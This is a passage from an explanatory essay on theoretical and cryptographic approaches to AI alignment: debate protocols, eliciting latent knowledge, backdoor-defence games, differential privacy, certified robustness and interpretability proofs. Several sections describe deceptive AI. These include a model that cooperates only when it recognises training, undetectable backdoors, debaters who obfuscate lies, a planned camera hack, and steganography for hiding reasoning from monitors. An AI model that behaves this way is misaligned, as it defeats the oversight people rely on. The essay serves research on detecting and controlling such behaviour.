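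The defence is stronger if funders can't tell in advance which work will succeed, and some evidence suggests they can't. Ioannidis describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments they went on to test in people had worked no better in animals than the ones they dropped. Hindsight's investigators found at least four cases in which a researcher disagreed with respected colleagues, left to find other funding, and developed what became a dominant technology. They thought strict cost-effectiveness rules would probably have prevented all four.

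### One particular result by a deadline

A society that funds pure research can wait for results and benefit from whatever turns up, but alignment researchers need a solution to a specific problem before AI systems become too capable to correct. A brilliant advance in video compression would improve the return on society's research funding without helping to solve that problem.

Suppose each of 100 independent lines of research has a 5% chance of eventually producing something useful. The chance that at least one does is 99.4%. If only one success in five would help with alignment, and only one in four of those would arrive in time, each line's chance falls to 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the 100 produces something that helps with alignment in time is then 22%.

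Alignment theorists can improve on this by working directly on the problem. If every success would help, each line of research has a 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25% chance of succeeding in time. The chance of at least one success in time is then 72% with 100 lines, but only 12% with 10. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of independent attempts matters so much. Ten groups that all assume they can analyse a finished network's weights might fail together, in which case they are closer to one attempt than ten.

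The requirement may also be less strict than this. Several different results could each reduce the risk, and a partial result might help people running experiments. If the alternative is a catastrophe, even a 12% chance of preventing it could be worth far more than the research costs. That would be a good reason to fund alignment theory, but it rests on the stakes and the prospects of the particular lines of research, and the usefulness of number theory adds very little to it. The researchers could also spend their time running experiments, so the case for theory depends on whether it would reduce the same risk by more than those experiments would.

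## Alignment problems written as games against an adversary

Alignment theorists have already written parts of their problem as games against an adversary, so we can judge the cryptographers' method partly by what these games have produced. The results range from an informal procedure that Christiano often ran in his head to theorems that rest on standard hardness assumptions. Broadly, the more exact games cover less of the alignment problem.

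### Algorithms and failure stories

Christiano's procedure has two roles, though he usually played both. A proposer describes a training algorithm. A critic then tries to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned model, or one that cannot compete with models trained less carefully. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm. The critic can assume almost anything about what neural networks learn, as long as the story doesn't contradict anything we know about the world.

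The simplest algorithm relies on human ratings. The AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they would show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would score well. In the critic's scenario, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that changes a few settings to open a security hole no rater would recognise, then sends a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker takes over the cameras and makes them show fake footage that looks better than any real future. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but for his purposes it only had to be plausible.

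Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences that people would miss. The critic then supposes that the AI's picture of the world came from an enormous search during training. The AI can predict things the cameras never show, such as what code a computer is running, but nobody can split the search into pieces small enough for assistants to repeat. Developers will fall behind their competitors if they refuse to use these predictions, but using them again risks a plan that hacks the cameras, which the assistants can't warn them about.

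Imitative generalization instead searches for a model of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help, and use to predict the videos. In the critic's story, the best such model describes everything in terms of atoms and reads the video data directly off the simulated computer. Explaining how atoms make up people and cameras would help the raters, but it would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the training leaves it out.

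Christiano then realized that this last story was impossible, because the simulation would have to include, in full detail, the computer running it. But the problem came back when he supposed a less detailed model that still used concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* turned this difficulty into a narrower problem and called the two players the builder and the breaker. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might then know about the theft and still correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond. The builder wants to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

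People can give the reporter correct answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters would match all of those answers. One translates the AI's internal information into an answer, while the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people have been fooled, and in those cases nobody has the right answer to train on. The builder might penalise slow reporters, hoping that imitating a person takes longer than translating. The breaker can then describe an AI whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating takes longer than imitating. ARC offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem in the worst case.

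Nobody has proved a theorem in this game. The players have to agree on whether a story is plausible, because there are no exact rules for deciding. Christiano admitted that the problem statement was extremely imprecise, and his estimate of 25–50% was only for the chance of finding an algorithm that survives such stories. He thought people could make the important parts of many stories exact, for example by specifying the formal language in which an imagined AI reasons and the order in which it draws conclusions.

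He would also have counted it as a success to find a single story that defeated every algorithm he could think of, because it would help explain what makes alignment hard. Such a story might also suggest an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, and he could then discard the stories that violated that assumption. Hardness assumptions play a similar role in cryptography.

### Debate as an interactive proof

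In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more formal way to help human raters. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier*. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had used the same framework to define zero knowledge.

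In the 2018 game, both provers have unlimited computing power, while the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work. If both provers play as well as possible, the judge gets the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

Adi Shamir proved that a single prover is enough for PSPACE, but his method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. We have no such description of human judgement and can only ask people questions and see how they answer. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, much as they do an ideal hash function. Shamir's theorem does not hold in general when the computation includes an oracle, but adding a competing prover recovers the result.

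The 2018 theorem has a serious weakness, because an honest debater may need unlimited computing power to win. Beth Barnes described the resulting *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in trial debates. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so that one part must be wrong but nobody can find out which.

Suppose a debater claims that a number n is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of n. Fast tests show that n isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor n to identify which one. If n has 617 digits and the debaters halve the range each time, they need about 1,024 rounds, and an honest debater who guesses has roughly a 2^-1,024 chance of being right in all of them. The hardness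 of factoring, which protects honest users in cryptography, protects the dishonest debater here.

### A judge who checks one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making one debater, Alice, write out the whole computation before the other, Bob, replies. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

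For example, suppose Alice claims that six expenses add up to 91:

| Expense | Amount | Correct running total | Alice's running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 5 | 54 | 64 |
| 5 | 18 | 72 | 82 |
| 6 | 9 | 81 | 91 |

Bob points to line 4. The judge adds 5 to Alice's previous total of 49, gets 54 rather than 64, and rules against her. Alice could have put the mistake on another line, but she couldn't have avoided making one, because correct additions lead to 81. If she had been honest, the judge would have found nothing wrong with any line Bob chose. With a million expenses, the judge would still check only one addition, and Bob could find the faulty line by redoing the sum, which would take him about as much work as it took Alice.

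Some lines might also depend on human judgement, such as whether a dinner was a business expense. The judge would have to settle that question only for the line in dispute. In the theorem for this kind of debate, the honest debater does only slightly more work than the original computation required, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

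Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues counted how many bits the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). If a circuit of s gates (elementary operations on bits) can do the computation, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Bob uses log₂ s bits to name a gate, and the judge then reads three more bits, the values Alice claimed for that gate's output and its two inputs. For a trillion gates, the total is about 43 bits. They also proved that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, whatever the method.

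People's judgements vary, so the 2023 paper also has a version for judges who give each answer with some probability. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree it has a clear flaw. Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

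For this version, the final answer must not be too sensitive to small changes in people's judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements is then proportional to K², but the constant is large. In the protocol as printed, the judge resolves Bob's objection by taking 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million when K = 1. As with loose reductions in cryptography, a better analysis might reduce this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean to check a version of this theorem with slightly different constants.

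The doubly efficient debate protocols also require Alice to write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. They therefore don't address Christiano's story about iterated amplification, which concerns an AI whose knowledge nobody can write out this way.

### Debate with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

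Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among 100, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, which he can give without finding the flaw, and there is a proof that he can produce them with limited extra computation.

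An honest Alice must also be able to win, so the theorem requires a condition called *stability*. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ should be small.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. Overturning the claim would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited and the claim is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps fails if any one step is wrong. If the bad step is equally likely to be any of the 100, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100. The protocol may reject such a proof even if it is correct. The 2025 paper suggests that debaters could give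 machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over the protocol's random choices, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. It also shows that, against any Alice, some Bob can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers her average payoff, but the difference can be tiny, and developers might need to run on the order of ρ^d debates to notice it. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about a million debates. Bob's extra computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level.

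The main theorem in an earlier version had an error because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as co-authors. The corrected version dates from July 2026. This is a small example of what Wei Dai feared, though as far as anyone knows, no deployed system relied on the faulty theorem.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. A model that answers nearly every question correctly but lies about a few very important ones could satisfy it, although Christiano would have rejected that model.

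Nobody seems to have shown that any trained system meets the conditions of these theorems. In some experiments with language models as debaters and judges, debate made judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish whether the models' arguments are stable, whether an honest model can answer all its own subclaims, or whether training ends near the equilibrium the theory assumes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the design of suitable training experiments to future work.

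### A single prover who can't change the answers

Debate also needs two well-matched models, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked in *How to Avoid Debate* when a single untrusted model would be enough. One model can't be enough for every computation that uses an oracle, because some results depend on all of the oracle's answers and the verifier would have to check each one.

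They therefore assumed that the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result doesn't change if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover first sends a short fingerprint of all the questions and answers it used, so that it can't change them later. It then proves that those answers lead to the claimed result, without the verifier having to read them all. Finally, the verifier picks some answers at random and checks them against human judgement. If the result can survive 1% wrong answers, a prover must give more than 1% wrong answers to change it. A verifier that checks 200 answers has at most about a 13% chance of missing all the wrong ones, and repeating the procedure lowers that chance. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total number of answers.

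Another of their protocols needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle has to be a polynomial of fairly low degree. The protocol has a full cryptographic security proof, which assumes that SIS, the lattice problem that Ajtai connected to the worst case, is hard. A standard method turns a database into such a polynomial, but there is no obvious reason why human judgement, which the oracle represents, should behave like one. Even robustness is so far only a reasonable guess about some tasks, and Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks have it to future work.

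### Backdoors as a game

A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally except on certain inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used backdoors as an analogy for an AI that cooperates when it recognises signs of being in training and stops cooperating when they are missing. Their game applies to any class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

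1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender wins by telling which it was.

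The defender can examine the whole function but has to judge only one input. The game is set up this way because Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model alone.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, or even choose f after seeing it, f could be the function with the oddity and f* the one without, and the defender could not tell an original from a modified copy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) compares the game with a similar one in which the distribution is fixed. Defence is harder when the attacker picks the distribution.

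If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer on one number, but on two numbers they can never answer 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. The defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise.

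The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers on random inputs, then checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains none of the changed answers. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors.

For example, let the VC dimension be 100 and ε be one in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, each with at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer, and the defender wins about 99.85% of the time. For a large neural network, this guarantee would cover only extremely rare changes, because the network's VC dimension is at least roughly its number of weights, which can be hundreds of billions.

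### Learning, obfuscation and decision trees

That defence can take exponential time. With a realistic limit on computation, the question becomes whether the class is *efficiently PAC learnable*, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn functions in it from random examples, with a high probability of being right on nearly all new ones. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class also has a fast defence. The reverse isn't true, at least in the random oracle model, where they constructed a class with a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm.

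They proved that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to undo. The second is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. The attacker begins with a scrambled program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker removes from the key whatever would reveal the answer on the trigger, writes in the opposite answer, and scrambles the result. To tell the two programs apart, a defender would have to see through the scrambling or recognise that a random-looking bit was wrong, and either would break one of the assumptions.

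Decision trees have a much faster defence if all inputs are equally likely. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and a backdoor may change at most a fraction 2^-60 of its answers. A random input reaches any particular leaf 30 checks deep with probability 2^-30, so it reaches some leaf at that depth or deeper with probability at most 1,000 × 2^-30, about one in a million. Every input that follows the same paths as the trigger in both the original and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer, so those two paths together must contain at least 60 checks. The trigger was random, so its path in the original tree almost certainly has fewer than 30, and its path in the backdoored tree must have more. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf at least 30 checks deep.

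This defence looks at how the function computes its answer and doesn't relearn anything, which makes it more relevant to alignment than its simplicity suggests. If ordinary training has produced a deceptive model, similar training might well produce another, so a defence based on relearning isn't very reassuring. A check that recognised the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training would have a better chance of working. But few such defences exist. The obvious one for logical formulas is to look for unusual inputs at each step, and Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that defeats it.

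The game also differs from real AI training in what the attacker can do and what the defender knows. In the game, a backdoor has to work for a random trigger, but a deceptive model's exceptions would come from the network's design and training data and need not be random. AI developers also know much more than the defender in the game, because they can watch the whole training process. In the proof about scrambled circuits, a defender who had the attacker's original key could find the trigger easily, which supports ARC's plan to monitor training.

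Other researchers have changed what the attacker or defender can do. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and colleagues, studies how to remove a backdoor without finding it. A defender who can query the suspect model freely may be able to repair it with less work than learning a clean one from scratch, but no such method works for every distribution of inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) covers attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data. If the rule behind the backdoor is easy enough to learn, a defender can, under certain assumptions, reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used. Poisoning is a more natural model of how a network might pick up bad behaviour, but someone looking for deception that arose by accident may have no labelled examples of it to learn from.

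### The UK agenda and a general security game

The British government has paid for some of this research. UK AISI's Alignment Project began as a fund of over £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million. UK AISI chose the project's research areas because its staff thought AI safety researchers underrated them, and it has announced funding for 60 projects in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. *How to Avoid Debate* acknowledges support from the Alignment Project. UK AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

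UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists the questions closest to this subject, including a group about *steganography*, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. A model could in theory use it to conceal its reasoning from people who monitor what it writes. Cryptographers know strong ways to hide messages, but these usually need many more sequential steps than a language model performs for each word, so it isn't clear that a model could learn them or that training would encourage it to. UK AISI wants bounds on how much a model could hide and how much of that would survive paraphrasing.

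On backdoors, the agenda repeats the main open question from the 2024 paper: whether there is a *natural* class of functions that defenders can protect efficiently but nobody can learn efficiently. Circuits with very few layers are a candidate. Another question in the agenda is how general undetectable backdoors are. One of the 2022 constructions relies on the hardness of LWE but needs a network with a special structure built from cosines, and an ordinary network might not allow anything similar.

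Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, tried to write one security game for AI systems in general. Depending on the powers chosen in advance, the adversary can tamper with the training data, inspect the model, query it, or add text to its input. The adversary then supplies a prompt and wins if the model's answer fails a condition φ, which is true of answers that are correct, useful and harmless. Trivial wins don't count, so an adversary who trains a model to say that elephants can fly can't win by asking whether they can.

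The adversary's advantage is how much more often the model fails than it would without an attack. If a model satisfies φ at least 95% of the time in normal use, an adversary who makes it fail 7% of the time has an advantage of 2%.

Villa and colleagues proved a security guarantee for combining a system that proposes answers with another that accepts or rejects them. If each is secure for its own part of φ, such as usefulness or harmlessness, the combination is secure for both parts. Cryptographers build large schemes from small ones in the same way, but nobody has yet proved that the components are secure in the AI case.

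They also found a conflict between keeping training data secret and learning from it. In a standard game for secrecy, the adversary picks two examples, the developer trains a model on one of them along with some other data, and the adversary has to tell from the model which one was used. They showed that a classifier secure in this sense could not learn to tell cats from dogs. If we swap correctly labelled pictures one at a time for wrongly labelled ones, and no single swap has a noticeable effect on the model, then all the swaps together have little effect either, so the model has hardly learned from the labels. The conflict is milder if developers accept a small leak from each example, since many small leaks can add up to useful learning.

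The largest difference from cryptography is that, according to Villa and colleagues, no program can compute φ. In the worked proof about encryption, the reduction could check with a single comparison whether the adversary had won, but a similar reduction for this game could not check this. The theorem about combining systems avoids the difficulty because it assumes that the systems being combined are already secure.

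## Guarantees for learned systems

A cryptographer who can't prove a scheme secure can change the scheme. Bellare and Rogaway put a random string into every PSS signature because it made a tight proof possible. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network this way. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's errors, and produces a working network made of billions of numbers. Developers can run the network, but they can't state what it computes in a form a proof could use. Networks with similar training and equally good results can have very different weights, so an explanation of one may not fit another. This is probably the best reason for the remark, in the exchange under Pragmatic AI Safety, that theory is more limited for deep learning.

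Theorists can sometimes avoid the problem by proving something about the training procedure instead of about what the network has learned. Differential privacy is the strongest example.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a server holds sensitive records and answers questions about them. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, defined what it would mean for the answers to protect each person. Let T(x) be everything an adversary sees when the database is x. For any two databases x and x′ that differ in one entry, any adversary and any possible result t, they required that

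|ln( Pr[T(x) = t] / Pr[T(x′) = t] )| ≤ ε.

If ε is 0.1, any result is at most e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely with your real entry as with a different one in its place. An adversary who starts out thinking two versions of your entry are equally likely can become at most 52.5% sure of either, even after learning everyone else's entries from another source.

To publish how many people in a database have a disease, the server can add random noise Y to the true count, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One person's entry changes the count by at most 1, and shifting the density by 1 changes its value at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the definition holds. With ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of 10, which hardly matters for a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 3 useless.

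The definition derives from semantic security but differs greatly in how much leakage it allows. Cryptographers want leakage to be negligible, but a useful statistic has to leak something. If the leakage were negligible, even changing every entry would barely affect the statistic, as in Villa and colleagues' argument about cats and dogs.

Dwork and colleagues also showed why the worst case matters. In their example, a server picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record, so it exposes somebody every time. Yet changing one person's entry affects what the server publishes with probability only 1/n, so its outputs before and after the change look almost identical by the usual average measure of similarity. The formula rules this server out because the published record would have had probability zero if that person's entry had been different, which makes the ratio infinite.

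The definition is also deliberately narrow. If a study shows that smoking is linked to heart disease, people may revise their guesses about a smoker's health. This doesn't violate the definition, because they would have learned the same thing if that smoker had stayed out of the study.

Most work on language models uses a looser version, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

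Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where M is the procedure, D and D′ are neighbouring datasets and S is any set of outputs. The small number δ allows for rare outcomes that break the ratio. In both versions, nothing that anyone later does with the output can weaken the guarantee, unless they go back to the data.

### The 2020 census

The U.S. Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. In earlier censuses, it had protected people mainly by swapping some records between places, and it kept the details secret. The bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) said that modern computers had made the older methods ineffective against people trying to identify individuals. Differential privacy, like a good cipher, stays safe when everyone knows how it works, so the bureau could publish the code.

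Choosing ε was harder. A trial version used 12.2, and users of the data complained about accuracy for small towns, tribal areas and racial groups. For the data that states use to draw electoral districts, the bureau settled on 19.61 (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing). By itself, that bound would let an adversary's odds of being right about someone's entry rise by a factor of e^19.61, or about 330 million, which is enough to go from 50% to 99.9999997% sure. This is an upper limit, and the real leak may be far smaller, but the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) judged that people's actual protection is harder to know at such high values.

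The method has since run into political trouble, though not because anyone had found a mistake in the mathematics. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported an order banning the bureau from using noise to protect privacy in its statistics. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned that the restrictions could reduce the data available for health research, presumably because the bureau may have to withhold figures it can't protect with noise.

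### Training with noise

Training a network privately is a matter of repeating the noisy count many times. Martín Abadi and colleagues described the standard method in 2016:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C.
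4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the result to adjust the weights.

Without step 3, one unusual example could change the sum enormously. With it, adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. An accounting theorem then adds up the leaks from all the training steps. The proof doesn't depend on what the network learns, so it holds even if the trained network is useless.

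When it came out in 2025, Google's VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion weights, was the largest open model trained this way from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ignoring δ, someone who was initially 50% sure that a given sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure from the model.

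Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61 × C, where C is the maximum size of any one sequence's contribution. Across a billion weights, the noise forms a random vector with a length of about 19,000 × C, so it would have been much larger than the combined contributions of a small batch.

The cost in accuracy was large:

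| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 (2019), not private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. They explained that, under the privacy guarantee, a fact found in only one training sequence has essentially no effect on the model's output, but the model may well repeat a fact found in many sequences.

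Google's team tested about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found none that the model had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* instead tested passages that appear at least five times in a large public dataset. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, against 10.9% for a comparable model trained without differential privacy. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which covers sequences, not people or facts. As with SSH, a user who reads only the word "private" could expect more than the proof covers.

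Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also leads models to make up false facts, rather than simply leave out rare ones. The definition of differential privacy doesn't cover this effect. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, a private model, were supported, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2, which predates the articles, scored 39.1%. The automatic checker often disagreed with human raters, but in a related experiment the raters also found more unsupported claims from the private model. This is probably because noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

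In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. VaultGemma did learn facts with ε = 2, presumably because its batches were much larger, so the exact thresholds don't carry over. But the experiment shows how much the guarantee can limit learning when there isn't much data.

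### Certified robustness

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. For years researchers proposed defences and others broke them, much as Euripides finds flaws in Athena's designs in the play about Kerberos. *Certified robustness* replaces this cycle with a theorem that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

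The most widely used method on large networks is randomized smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, we add random noise to many copies of it, classify them all, and take the most common answer. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if p is above ½, no change to the image smaller than

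R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. If an attacker moves the image a distance r, the noisy copies move with it, and in the worst case the share of copies with the original answer falls to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5). That share is still 75% at r = 0.3 and reaches 50% only at r = 0.64, where another answer could win. The argument works for any classifier because the normal distribution of the noise limits how fast the vote can change.

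Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the radius certified at 99.9% confidence is at most about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and trains a second network to predict the votes instead.

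Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly under any change up to a given distance. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5, while the best ordinary classifiers get about 90% right with no guarantee. A change of distance 0.64, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of the usual size, shifts each colour value by less than half a step on the 255-step scale of a normal image file.

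Ordinary classifiers are right more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares certified results on this set, measuring a change to a picture as the sum of the absolute changes to all its colour values. With a network trained on noisy pictures, one method that uses uniform noise certifies 69.8% of the pictures for a total change of 0.5, but only 29.2% for a total of 3. With an ordinarily trained network, the same method certifies 10.2% at 0.5, which is about as good as guessing.

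A certificate of this kind provides very little evidence about what a model is trying to do. It guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, but that answer can be wrong even when the certified radius is large. A model that behaves well only in tests could still be stable under small changes to its input, because a test and a real opportunity to do harm may differ by thousands of words. Similarly, the trigger in the backdoor-defence game need not be close to any ordinary input. Distance between texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse it.

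### Proofs from interpretability

A more direct approach is to find out how a trained network works and turn the explanation into a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small networks trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all of them. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of the network.

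The networks compare numbers using attention, a set of weights that says how much each input counts. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and the network then copies whatever gets the most attention. Suppose the input is 40, 39, 39, 39. The 40 still gets roughly 53% of the attention, and smaller numbers in place of the 39s would compete less. A proof can therefore check a limited set of difficult cases and cover the others by argument. Averaged over 151 trained networks, the results were:

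| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Analyse the main parts of the network separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly for measuring how good an explanation is, since accurate and simple ones give tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

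The difficulty comes from whatever the explanation leaves out. If 100 unexplained errors of size 1 point in random directions, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for all 100 pointing the same way and adding up to 100. The bound can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10, even if the real error is tiny.

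The 2024 proofs also had to be written by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features shared across many layers. The resulting guarantee is empty for a whole language model, even one that writes only simple children's stories, but not for some single layers. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this. With these crosscoders, the layer retained about 60% of its performance when they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder.

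Even if it succeeded completely, the method could prove lower bounds only on scores that someone can specify exactly. This would cover a property like "outputs the largest number," but "never deceives the user" is hard to specify.

### Heuristic explanations

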